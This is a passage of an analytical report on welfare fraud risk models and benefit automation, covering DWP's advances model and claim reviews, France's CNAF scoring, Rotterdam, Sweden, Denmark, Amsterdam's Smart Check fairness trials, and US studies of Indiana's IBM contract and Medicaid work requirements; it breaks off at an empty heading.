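In both cases the model misses more than nine in ten fraudulent requests. Precision is unlikely to be much above 30%, because at roughly £600 per request that would imply more than £62 million of fraud a year, and DWP estimates fraud and error in advances for 2024–25 at between zero and £60 million. These rough calculations suggest that DWP has set the threshold high and refers few people, which limits both the number of honest claimants it delays and the amount it can save.

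DWP makes a larger claim for the model in the fairness assessment, stating that it "contributed to more than halving" the scale of advances fraud. Schofield's letter gives estimates of £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. The two ranges overlap so much that the fall could be small. The model's direct savings of about £1.5 million a year could account for little of the fall, though Schofield credits DWP's controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud indirectly. Some fraudsters may have given up once DWP tightened its checks, but there were several new checks, and nobody has separated the model's effect from that of the others.

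Schofield also told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share of advance requests is fraudulent. Yet DWP must have calculated a rate of fraud in its random sample to say that the model does 2.9 times better. The sample may be too small for a precise national estimate, or caseworkers' judgements may be too rough, but publishing the rate would let outsiders replace most of the assumptions in the table above.

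Nobody knows whether the model saves more money than it costs. DWP told the auditors it could not separate the cost of building and running the model from its other spending on data analysis. When a reporter asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost, DWP did not answer and repeated that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project argues that such small gains cast doubt on whether the model is proportionate, since DWP had justified it partly by the scale of the fraud. Her point has some force for non-UK nationals and older applicants, who face more of the needless checks. A defender could reply that DWP's previous approach, an appointment for everybody, inconvenienced far more honest people.

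On 10 July 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) wrote to the committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter on 3 September. MPs have continued to ask for results by group. In October, one asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share was upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The answer, which UK Parliament published on 22 October, was that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it included none of the rates. The answer is accurate if a caseworker's review of an advance does not count as an investigation, but it omits the one model whose rates DWP had already partly published.

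### Testing a model for claim reviews

Far more people face a Targeted Case Review, DWP's check on Universal Credit claims already in payment. Staff ask the claimant for evidence such as bank statements, usually through the online account, and then interview her by telephone. DWP may suspend her benefit if she does not send the evidence within two weeks.

DWP began the reviews in February 2022 with seven staff and had about 6,000 by 2024–25, including employees of a contractor, TP. They completed 1.15 million reviews in the three years to March 2025. Until recently, DWP chose claims for review using simple rules, plus some at random, and did not use machine learning.

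The rules have not been especially good at picking out claims with errors. Reviewers found errors in 32% of the claims they checked in 2022–23, 24% the next year and 20% in 2024–25, as the number of reviews rose from 25,000 to 924,000 a year. The share commonly falls when an agency starts with the most suspicious cases and works down the list. But DWP had expected 24% in 2024–25, and it found errors in 24% of the random sample of claims that it checks for its national statistics. On the face of it, DWP would have found more errors by choosing claims at random.

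DWP replied that the two figures are not comparable. In the national sample, staff record any error of 10p or more, while reviewers look for larger ones. The objection is fair, and DWP says elsewhere that targeting raises the share of claims found to be wrong by around 12 percentage points. Comparing targeted and random reviews using the same error threshold, and reporting the money involved, would show how much the rules add.

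The reviews look better than the advances model in financial terms. The National Audit Office puts their savings at £581 million to March 2025 and their cost at £358 million, or about £505 saved and £311 spent per review. The savings are partly based on an estimate of how long each error would have continued if nobody had found it. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports more than £1 billion in "expected" savings over much the same period. The figures may differ because the two sources count different amounts as already saved.

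These figures leave out the burden a review places on the claimant. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had gone through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. Charities told the auditors that reviewers ask for a great deal of information and doubted whether all of it was necessary. At a hit rate of 20%, four out of five people who supply this information have nothing wrong with their claims.

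IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reported on 19 November that DWP is testing a machine-learning model to choose some Universal Credit claims for review. DWP says that the model will only help select cases and that staff will make every decision. DWP had been developing such a model since at least 2025, alongside three others to detect undeclared partners, savings and self-employment earnings.

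A good result in the test may not last. DWP used an earlier risk score to choose housing benefit claims for review. In its pilot, 64% of the claims it flagged contained fraud or error, but between 2020 and 2023 only about a third did, according to The Canary (2024), a left-wing news site citing the Guardian. The score was still useful if a random check would have found errors in, say, a fifth of claims. But about two-thirds of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong, compared with about one-third in the pilot. DWP could guard against a similar drop by continuing to review some claims at random after the test ends and publishing the hit rates for random and flagged claims every year.

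### France's family benefits fund

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) pays family benefits, housing support and a minimum income to millions of French households. It has scored claimants since about 2010. Since January 2026 it has used a new version of the scoring system, and it has published that version's code.

The new model is a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up a weight for each of a household's characteristics and converts the total, *z*, into a probability, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). In an invented example, every household starts at −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. Earnings that change from month to month add 0.7, and a recent move adds 0.4. A family with both characteristics has a total of −1.1 and a probability of 25%, so an inspector is more likely to visit it even though it has done nothing wrong.

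CNAF's model predicts whether a household has received overpayments of more than €600 in six months. An overpayment can come from an honest mistake or from the fund's own error, so a high score is not a prediction of fraud. The €600 threshold also affects who gets a high score. A household that receives less than €100 a month cannot have been overpaid by that much in six months. Overpayments can easily exceed the threshold when a household depends on several income-tested benefits, so the model will tend to give poorer households higher scores even if they make no more mistakes than others.

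La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the code of two older versions of the risk score and published its analysis in 2023. The group found that a person's score rose if they had a low income, were unemployed, received the minimum income, paid a high rent relative to their earnings, or combined work with a disability allowance. It argues that this discriminates against people in precarious circumstances, and it has joined other organisations in a case before France's highest administrative court.

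The fund replied that the model looks for errors, which are most common where benefits depend on changing incomes, and that an inspector makes the decision. Both sides may be right about the facts, since irregular income does make mistakes more likely and poor people have irregular incomes more often. They disagree about whether the state may respond by inspecting poor people more, when it could ask for less information or collect it from employers. The findings about the older code do not automatically apply to the 2026 model, which has a different target and different weights. An outsider can use published code to calculate the score of any invented household, but also needs data about the people the model scores to find out which groups it actually sends to inspectors.

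The model accounts for under 1% of all CNAF's checks but 6.5% of the checks carried out by inspectors. Both figures can be true because most checks are automatic comparisons with other records, which a family may never notice. If a fund made a million checks and inspectors carried out 100,000 of them, a model used to select 6.5% of the inspections would account for 6,500 checks, or 0.65% of the total. The larger percentage is the relevant one for someone worried about intrusion, because an inspector can question a family at home and go through its bank statements.

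### Rotterdam's model, rebuilt by reporters

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to score about 30,000 people on welfare each year, and used the scores to help decide whom to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and published their results in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

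With a working copy of the model, the reporters could change one fact about an invented person and see how this affected the score. The model used 315 characteristics, including age, sex, command of Dutch, the length of the person's last relationship, and a caseworker's opinion of the person's ability to influence others. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch each tended to raise the score. The model did not use ethnicity, but language was a partial proxy for it.

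This method can prove that a characteristic changes the score, which DWP's comparison of group averages cannot. It is less useful for establishing whether the change was justified. If parents' claims contained more errors, for instance because the rules for them are more complicated, a higher score for parents would be accurate, though it might still be unfair. This could not be determined from the city's data, because the model was trained on 12,707 past investigations and the city had not chosen all of the people investigated at random. If investigators had looked harder at migrants, they would have found more errors among them.

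Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published. The city's audit office had warned in 2021 that variables such as language could produce biased results. Unlike most agencies, Rotterdam then helped outsiders examine the model.

### Sweden's random sample and Denmark's closed one

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to choose which claims to investigate for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. The agency would not give journalists the model. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead obtained data that an official inspectorate had collected on roughly 6,000 people the agency investigated in 2017. They published their analysis in 2024.

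Because about 1,000 of those people had been chosen at random rather than by the model, the journalists could estimate how common errors were in each group and compare that with how often the model selected its members. They found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. Among people whose claims were correct, members of these groups were also more likely to be selected than others.

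This is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than DWP's assessment. It covers sex and foreign background, which DWP could not or did not test, and it counts the honest people directly. But it describes only one year's selections, and without access to the model the journalists could not say which inputs caused the differences. Försäkringskassan answered that its system complied with Swedish law and that its staff, not the model, decided whether a claim was wrong.

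Denmark uses such models much more widely. DWP told Britain's auditors that Denmark has around 100 to help tackle fraud, and cited the country as an example of what public bodies can do when their data is compatible. Amnesty International was much more critical of the same linked records in *Coded Injustice* (2024), its report on Udbetaling Danmark, the agency that pays most Danish benefits.

One of the Danish models Amnesty examined, Really Single, estimates whether a person who claims as a single adult has a partner. DWP's pilot model for undeclared partners has the same purpose. Really Single looks for unusual living arrangements, and Amnesty argues that this puts at risk people whose households differ from the Danish norm, such as migrants who live with several generations of their family. Another Danish model looks for people who may have moved abroad while still receiving benefits,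 and takes account of their ties to other countries.

Udbetaling Danmark gave Amnesty redacted documents about how some of the models worked, but refused to provide the data needed to test the models' results. It rejected Amnesty's conclusions and maintained that using citizenship in a model was not processing sensitive personal data. Amnesty's argument about who is at risk is plausible given what the models look for, but Amnesty could not calculate how often the models selected migrants or how often those selections were wrong. Udbetaling Danmark could calculate both from its own records.

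## Amsterdam's trial and the conflict between measures of fairness

DWP's figures for non-UK nationals showed that a model's referrals can be about equally accurate for two groups while honest people in one group are checked far more often. Better programming cannot always remove this conflict between measures of fairness, because it follows from arithmetic. Amsterdam encountered it when trying to build a fair model for checking welfare applications.

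### Why an imperfect score cannot be fair in every way

A model has equal precision if its flags are right equally often in each group, so an investigator can treat every flag alike. It has equal false positive rates if it flags the same share of correct claims in each group, so honest people are equally likely to avoid investigation whatever their group.

Suppose groups A and B each make 1,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong in group A and 100 in group B. A model flags 60% of the wrong claims in each group. Its designer can then equalise either precision or the false positive rate:

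| | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision, group A | 120 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 50% | 15% |
| Equal precision, group B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 50% | 6.7% |
| Equal false positive rates, group A | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 60% | 10% |
| Equal false positive rates, group B | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40% | 10% |

When precision is equal across the two groups, an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to be checked as one in group B. If the false positive rates are equal instead, most flags are wrong in group B but right in group A.

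Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the general relationship while studying scores that American courts use to predict reoffending. It rearranges the earlier formula for precision, with *b* again the base rate, *t* the share of wrong claims flagged and *f* the false positive rate, and with *p* for precision:

*f* = *t* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If *t* and *p* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, *f* must differ too. The designer can equalise both *p* and *f* only by letting *t* vary. In the example, to have a precision of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, the system would have to catch 80 of the 200 wrong claims in group A and 90 of the 100 in group B.

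Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They set three conditions. The first is that a score of, say, 30% means a 30% chance of error in every group. The second is that people with wrong claims have the same average score in every group, and the third is that people with correct claims do too. A scoring method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate of error. It can come close to meeting all three only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups' rates are almost the same. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

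The size of the conflict depends on how much the share of wrong claims differs between the groups. If 11% of group A's claims were wrong instead of 20%, equal precision would give false positive rates of 7.4% and 6.7%, a difference few people would notice.

But an agency rarely knows the true error rates. Suppose groups A and B each make 1,000 claims, and 10% of the claims in each group are wrong. Officials check 400 random claims from group A and 100 from group B, and find 40 errors in group A and 10 in group B. If the agency treats unchecked claims as correct, its records show error rates of 4% and 1%. Training a model only on checked claims avoids this mistake, but officials may still be biased in how they choose or judge the claims they check, which is also a risk with the Rotterdam and DWP records.

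### Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) in 2019, when the childcare benefits affair had already discredited one risk model in the Netherlands. Caseworkers screened each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to take over the screening, sending fewer people to investigators and finding more errors among them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

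The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for those traits, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up contributions from individual characteristics, so that staff could see what raised a score. The model flagged applications scoring above 0.56 for investigation. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third decided the application.

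The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in this data. Staff had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

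For its main test of fairness, the city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports calls this the false positive share. It differs from the false positive rate, which leaves out people whose applications did deserve investigation. The choice of measure affects how biased the original model looks:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
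|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were much more likely to be flagged. The figures imply that staff had labelled about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data as worth investigating. With rates that far apart, the model could not have satisfied every measure of fairness. Nobody knows how much of the gap came from real differences between the applicants and how much from the way staff labelled them.

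### Bias before launch, and the reweighting

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

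The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. Their errors showed the opposite bias, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often. So although the model had learned from the city's own investigations, it had not simply copied the bias in the existing screening.

To correct the model, the data scientists used reweighting, which gives some training cases more influence than others. Suppose the data contains 1,000 Western applicants, 400 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 1,000 non-Western applicants, 600 of them labelled that way. A standard version of reweighting counts each investigation-worthy Western case as 1.25 cases and each investigation-worthy non-Western case as 0.83. It reverses these weights for the other cases. Half of each group's weighted cases are then labelled investigation-worthy, so the model is less likely to penalise characteristics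 that are common among non-Western applicants.

Reweighting makes good sense if the recorded difference came from biased checking. If the difference was real, it removes information from the model in exchange for a more even burden. The city could not tell which was true, but it had decided that an even burden mattered more.

On the same test data, the reweighted model had almost equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city had not checked the model's results for parents.

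Mathematically, no model can achieve perfect equality on every measure of fairness at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further and says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But a crude model can improve on several measures together if its designers find better data. In Amsterdam's trial, though, the correction widened some of the other gaps.

### The claimants' council

The city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved the project. It also presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that advised the city on welfare.

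In March 2022 the council called for the project to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, which publishes the city's research, lists three objections. The model used year of birth, which the council considered discriminatory. It processed a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities. And the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control. In support of the second objection, the council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check screened for mistakes as well as fraud, so it could have found problems in more than 3% of applications, but needless checks are harder to avoid when few applications have problems.

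The developers removed age and some other variables, then continued the experiment. This addressed the complaint about year of birth, but the council had objected to the whole experiment and took no further part in it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that a model might treat migrants and non-migrants equally on average, and men and women equally on average, while still wrongly flagging migrant women more often. The reweighting could not settle this problem. Testing every combination of traits would soon leave too few people in each group to measure anything.

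### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in 2023. The city says the pilot began in April, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, which left no caseworker results from the same months to compare with the model's.

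The bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Caseworkers had previously wrongly flagged these two groups more often.

According to the journalists, the model also sent more people for investigation than the old process and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. In the city's final evaluation, as summarised by openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts may differ partly because there was no comparison group, so each side had to choose which earlier results to use as a benchmark.

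The model probably flagged too many applicants because half the cases in its training data deserved investigation, a higher share than among ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the 0.56 threshold to compensate. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, the gap would be 22%. A model equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

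In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Outsiders know this much because Amsterdam gave the journalists the model and ran their tests on its confidential records. The city returned only totals, so the journalists had to trust its figures. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

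### What the failure showed

De Zwart argues that a government should not use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do, however carefully it balances the errors. That description only loosely fits Smart Check, which assessed applications already on file, not applicants' future conduct. But the model did cast suspicion on people because they resembled others whom officials had investigated. De Zwart would rather the city used an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

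Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the model needed about another 12 months of work. His estimate has some statistical support. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the invented example, the city would have needed about 6,000 applications, nearly four times as many as it had. If the 1,600 applications arrived over three months, collecting 6,000 would have taken about a year. But applicants would have faced wrongful investigations in the meantime, and gaps affecting smaller groups would have taken longer to detect.

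The outcome can also be seen as a success for oversight. The city set a condition, tested the model on a limited number of people and stopped when it could not show that the model met the condition. Robodebt continued for years after officials had much stronger evidence against it. However, Amsterdam's decision depended on one alderman's willingness to stop, which the claimants' council had asked the city to do 20 months earlier.

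Ending the trial also sent applicants back to caseworkers, whose errors, according to the city's own figures, affected women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why the city held software to a higher standard than staff, whose bias it had made no systematic attempt to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing system discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

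The pilot results were a good reason not to adopt this version of Smart Check. They don't show that every such model would fail, because the sample was small and the threshold was probably wrong. But they are evidence against relying on a fairness test done before launch. The reweighted model had passed such a test on older applications, and the city had told residents in its public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive trait.

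### Who chose the measure

Officials chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations harm people and that this burden should fall evenly. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the city's teams questions to guide such choices, including whether they trust the labels in their data and whether the model leads to help or punishment. For models that lead to punishment, the handbook directs teams to false positives but leaves them several measures to choose from.

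Another Amsterdam team chose a different measure for a model used to find illegal holiday rentals. In a blog post, City of Amsterdam data scientists explain that they and the department using the model settled on equal false positive rates. They reasoned that residents who had done nothing wrong should all have the same chance of being investigated.

In the original Smart Check figures, non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off on the welfare team's measure and 70% worse off on the rental team's. The figures differ because the welfare team divided wrongful flags by everyone in the group, while the rental team's measure, the false positive rate, divides them only by the people staff had not labelled as worth investigating. If staff label more of a group as worth investigating, fewer of its members can be wrongly flagged, so the burden on the rest looks lighter on the welfare team's measure.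 The city would have had a larger bias to correct if it had used the false positive rate.

In June 2026 the Dutch standards body NEN published a voluntary national agreement on profiling algorithms that includes another measure of fairness. TNO, a research organisation that helped write the agreement, says in *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) that one minimum requirement is demographic parity, meaning that a group's share of the people selected should be close to its share of the population. An agency must justify a large deviation or revise its approach. Smart Check's original model, which flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, would have needed such a justification. Demographic parity does not rely on the labels, which is an advantage when past checking was biased. But an agency would also have to justify the results of an accurate model if one group really did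 make more errors.

According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, concluded that they can measure a difference between groups but cannot establish whether it is justified. She thinks automated systems could work in some cases if agencies built them properly, but that they might be so expensive that the money would be better spent preventing fraud.

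Amsterdam's elected council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot, so it had no chance to debate what would count as a justified difference before officials built the model. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said councillors were being informed rather than asked, and that questions such as what counts as bias belong to politics.

The city abolished the claimants' council in January 2024. The explanatory note to the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024) says an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The note does not mention Smart Check. The City of Amsterdam's (2025) rules for a new advisory council bar former members of the old one from joining.

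## Field studies of who gains and loses support

Amsterdam could not tell whether its model did better than caseworkers, partly because its pilot had no comparison group. Other changes to benefits administration affected only some counties or age groups, so researchers could compare the people affected with those who were not.

### Indiana's call centres

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for SNAP, Medicaid and TANF (a cash benefit for poor families with children). People would apply online or by telephone. State officials still made the final decisions, but about 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres.

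*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how casework changed under IBM. Before, a local caseworker guided each family through the forms. Under IBM, a computer put each task in a queue, and applicants spoke to someone different every time they called. They also had to resend documents that the welfare office already held on paper. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the denial notice did not identify the mistake. One woman who was in hospital with terminal cancer lost her benefits for missing a renewal interview, although she had called to explain.

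IBM's system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008. The state then halted the expansion because of poor performance and ended the contract in December 2009. Wu and Meyer compared enrolment in the 59 counties with enrolment in the others, leaving out the two most populous. They used records of nearly 3 million recipients, linked to tax data. Enrolment in the two groups of counties had moved in parallel before the rollout.

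The comparison matters because a recession was pushing more people to apply. Suppose the automated counties and the others each start with 1,000 SNAP recipients, and a year later the automated counties have 935 and the others have 1,100. The automated counties have lost only 65 people, but the estimated effect is a 15% loss because they would presumably have reached 1,100 without IBM.

| Programme | Effect on enrolment after one year | Effect on the monthly exit rate | Effect on enrolment four years after IBM's system ended |
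|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | −24% | +1.05 percentage points | None |
| SNAP | −15% | +0.74 points | −3% (not statistically significant) |
| Medicaid | −4% | +0.04 points (not statistically significant) | −2% |

TANF families had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while people on Medicaid usually renewed once a year. TANF families were also poorer, so they might have coped less well. To separate the two explanations, Wu and Meyer followed people who were receiving all three benefits before the rollout. Over three years, their TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% and SNAP enrolment by 4.2%, but Medicaid enrolment barely changed. Since the people were the same, the renewal process must explain most of the difference.

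The study also found that people who joined SNAP in the automated counties had incomes 8.9% lower than would otherwise be expected, which suggests that the new process deterred better-off applicants. But people who left SNAP were also poorer, by 7.9%, and more likely to be disabled. Economists have long argued that a tedious application can be useful because people who need the money least will not bother. In Indiana this seems to have held for applications but not for renewals. The average SNAP recipient ended up slightly poorer, so an official who checked only the average would have concluded that the hurdles were directing aid to those who needed it most.

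Wu and Meyer measured enrolment, not entitlement, so some of the people who left may have been ineligible. Indiana introduced IBM's system in whole regions at once, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the fall in Medicaid enrolment was no longer statistically significant. The state also brought in new software, hired a contractor, took away people's own caseworkers and demanded documents again, all as part of the same package. The study measures the effect of the whole package, and an online system that kept the caseworkers might have done much less damage.

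### Arkansas's work-reporting rule

In June 2018, Arkansas became the first state to make Medicaid depend on work, a month after a judge barred its formula for allocating care hours. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to report 20 hours a week of work or another approved activity, or show that they were exempt. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by April 2019, when a federal judge stopped the policy.

Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults before and during Arkansas' work requirement. According to the Commonwealth Fund, they compared the affected age group with younger and older adults and with people in three other states. The Los Angeles Times' *Arkansas’ Medicaid work requirement left people uninsured without boosting employment* (2019) reports that the uninsured rate in the affected group rose from 10.5% in 2016 to 14.5% in 2018, while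 employment fell from about 42% to just under 39%. More than 95% of the people whom the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt, so for most of them it tested whether they could report work they were already doing. A third of the targeted group had heard nothing about the rule.

*Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020), a follow-up study, surveyed 2,706 adults in late 2019 and concluded that the coverage losses had largely reversed after the ruling and that employment had not risen. In the unadjusted figures, however, the share of the age group with Medicaid or subsidised private cover fell from 70.5% in 2016 to 63.7% in 2018 and recovered only to 66.1%, according to MMIT's *Did Arkansas’ Medicaid Work Requirements Boost Employment?* The finding that the losses largely reversed presumably depends on the comparison with other states, where coverage may also have fallen.

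A later study using national survey data, *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025), links the rule to a rise of 4.4 percentage points in the share of people without insurance. The rise was 7.4 points among people below the poverty line. The rule reduced employment by an estimated 0.7 points, but this result could easily be chance. The policy lasted less than a year, so neither team could test whether such a rule raises employment over a longer period.

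### Enrolling and renewing people from existing data

Automation can also remove a step for applicants. In Massachusetts, some people who had applied for subsidised health insurance and qualified for a free plan never chose one. The state used to choose for them, then stopped. Shepard and Wagner, in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, found that requiring people to take this extra step cut enrolment by 33%. The people it excluded were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

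Medicaid has a similar mechanism for renewals. States must first try to renew a person's coverage *ex parte*, by checking wage records and other data without asking the person for anything. The value of this became clear in 2023, when states resumed the renewal checks they had paused during the pandemic. More than 25 million people lost coverage, about 69% of them for procedural reasons, according to the health research organisation KFF.

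Automatic renewal systems can also contain coding errors. Children can keep Medicaid at higher family incomes than their parents can. In September 2023 the federal Medicaid agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), announced that systems in about 30 states had been checking eligibility by household instead of by person. If the data showed that a child qualified but a parent might not, the system sent the family a form, and the child lost coverage if nobody returned it. The states had to restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people.

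In France, people on the minimum income or the in-work benefit must declare their earnings every three months. CNAF, the family benefits fund, now fills in the figures reported by employers and other bodies, and claimants correct them if necessary. It tried this in five *départements* from October 2024 and extended it to the whole country in March 2025. The change should prevent many honest mistakes, including the overpayments that CNAF uses its risk model to find. But claimants have to notice when an employer has reported the wrong wage, as Universal Credit claimants do in Britain, and people who have never applied still get nothing. A good way to measure the effect would be to compare errors in the five trial areas with those elsewhere before March 2025.

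### Checking work for 20 million people

A 2025 federal law extends a rule like Arkansas's to most of the country. It covers the roughly 20 million adults who have Medicaid through the programme's expansion. When they apply, and every six months afterwards, they must be working, studying or volunteering, or be exempt because of illness, caring duties or another listed reason. A monthly income of $580 is enough to meet the requirement.

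Drew Gonshorowski, who runs Nebraska's Medicaid programme, believes Medicaid's work requirements will help people towards economic stability, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). Supporters also expect the requirements to save the federal government about $325 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that they will leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, as Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports.

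#### What the states can see

How many people lose coverage will depend partly on how much states can verify without asking them. In *An Early Look at Policy Decisions*, Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 43 affected states (counting Washington, DC) between January and March. Most planned to reuse income data from other benefits, and 25 planned to use the Work Number, a payroll database owned by the credit agency Equifax. Thirty-two planned to search Medicaid treatment records for people too ill to work.

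Officials from eight states estimated that data matching could settle the status of 60% to 80% of current enrollees. If that held for all 20 million, between 4 million and 8 million people would have to prove their status themselves. Matching works worst for new applicants. Wage records arrive late, so someone who started a job last month may look unemployed, and a cancer patient who has never been on Medicaid has no Medicaid treatment records to match.

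The states also had little time to add new data sources, and 29 called this a major barrier. Six planned to use AI to process documents, improve matching or support staff. A June 2026 CMS press release lists $200 million in grants for state systems and more than $600 million in promised help from technology companies. Most states were relying on their existing suppliers, most often Deloitte, which built Tennessee's system. Nebraska owns its eligibility software, and Gonshorowski told Nebraska Public Media that this made it easier to adapt (*As Medicaid work requirements go into effect Friday*).

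Congress left some choices about the new Medicaid rules to the states. At least six states are demanding documents immediately, although federal rules let them take a person's word for the first year, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). Most states will check one month of activity when someone applies, but Indiana and Idaho will check three. A seasonal worker could therefore qualify in one state and not in another, even if both states used the same software.

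#### Nebraska's first results

Nebraska applied the Medicaid work mandate to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing enrollees from 1 July. The state expected to use databases to confirm the status of about 72% of some 70,000 people, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*.

Georgetown Center for Children and Families, which opposes the policy, analyses the state's first figures in *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). At least 1,090 people had lost coverage or been refused it. Of those who lost it at renewal, 92% had not provided information the state asked for. Another 4,434 applicants could not enrol for "any other reason", a category the state had not explained. If all of them had also had problems with paperwork, the total would be 5,524.

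Nebraska renewed coverage for 2,449 people because they met the requirement, and 97% of them met it through their income. That is encouraging for people with a steady wage, whose earnings are easy to find, but it also means very few people kept their coverage by studying or volunteering. The figures do not show how many of those who lost coverage were working or exempt. Nebraska could find out by contacting a random sample of them.

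#### The reprieve

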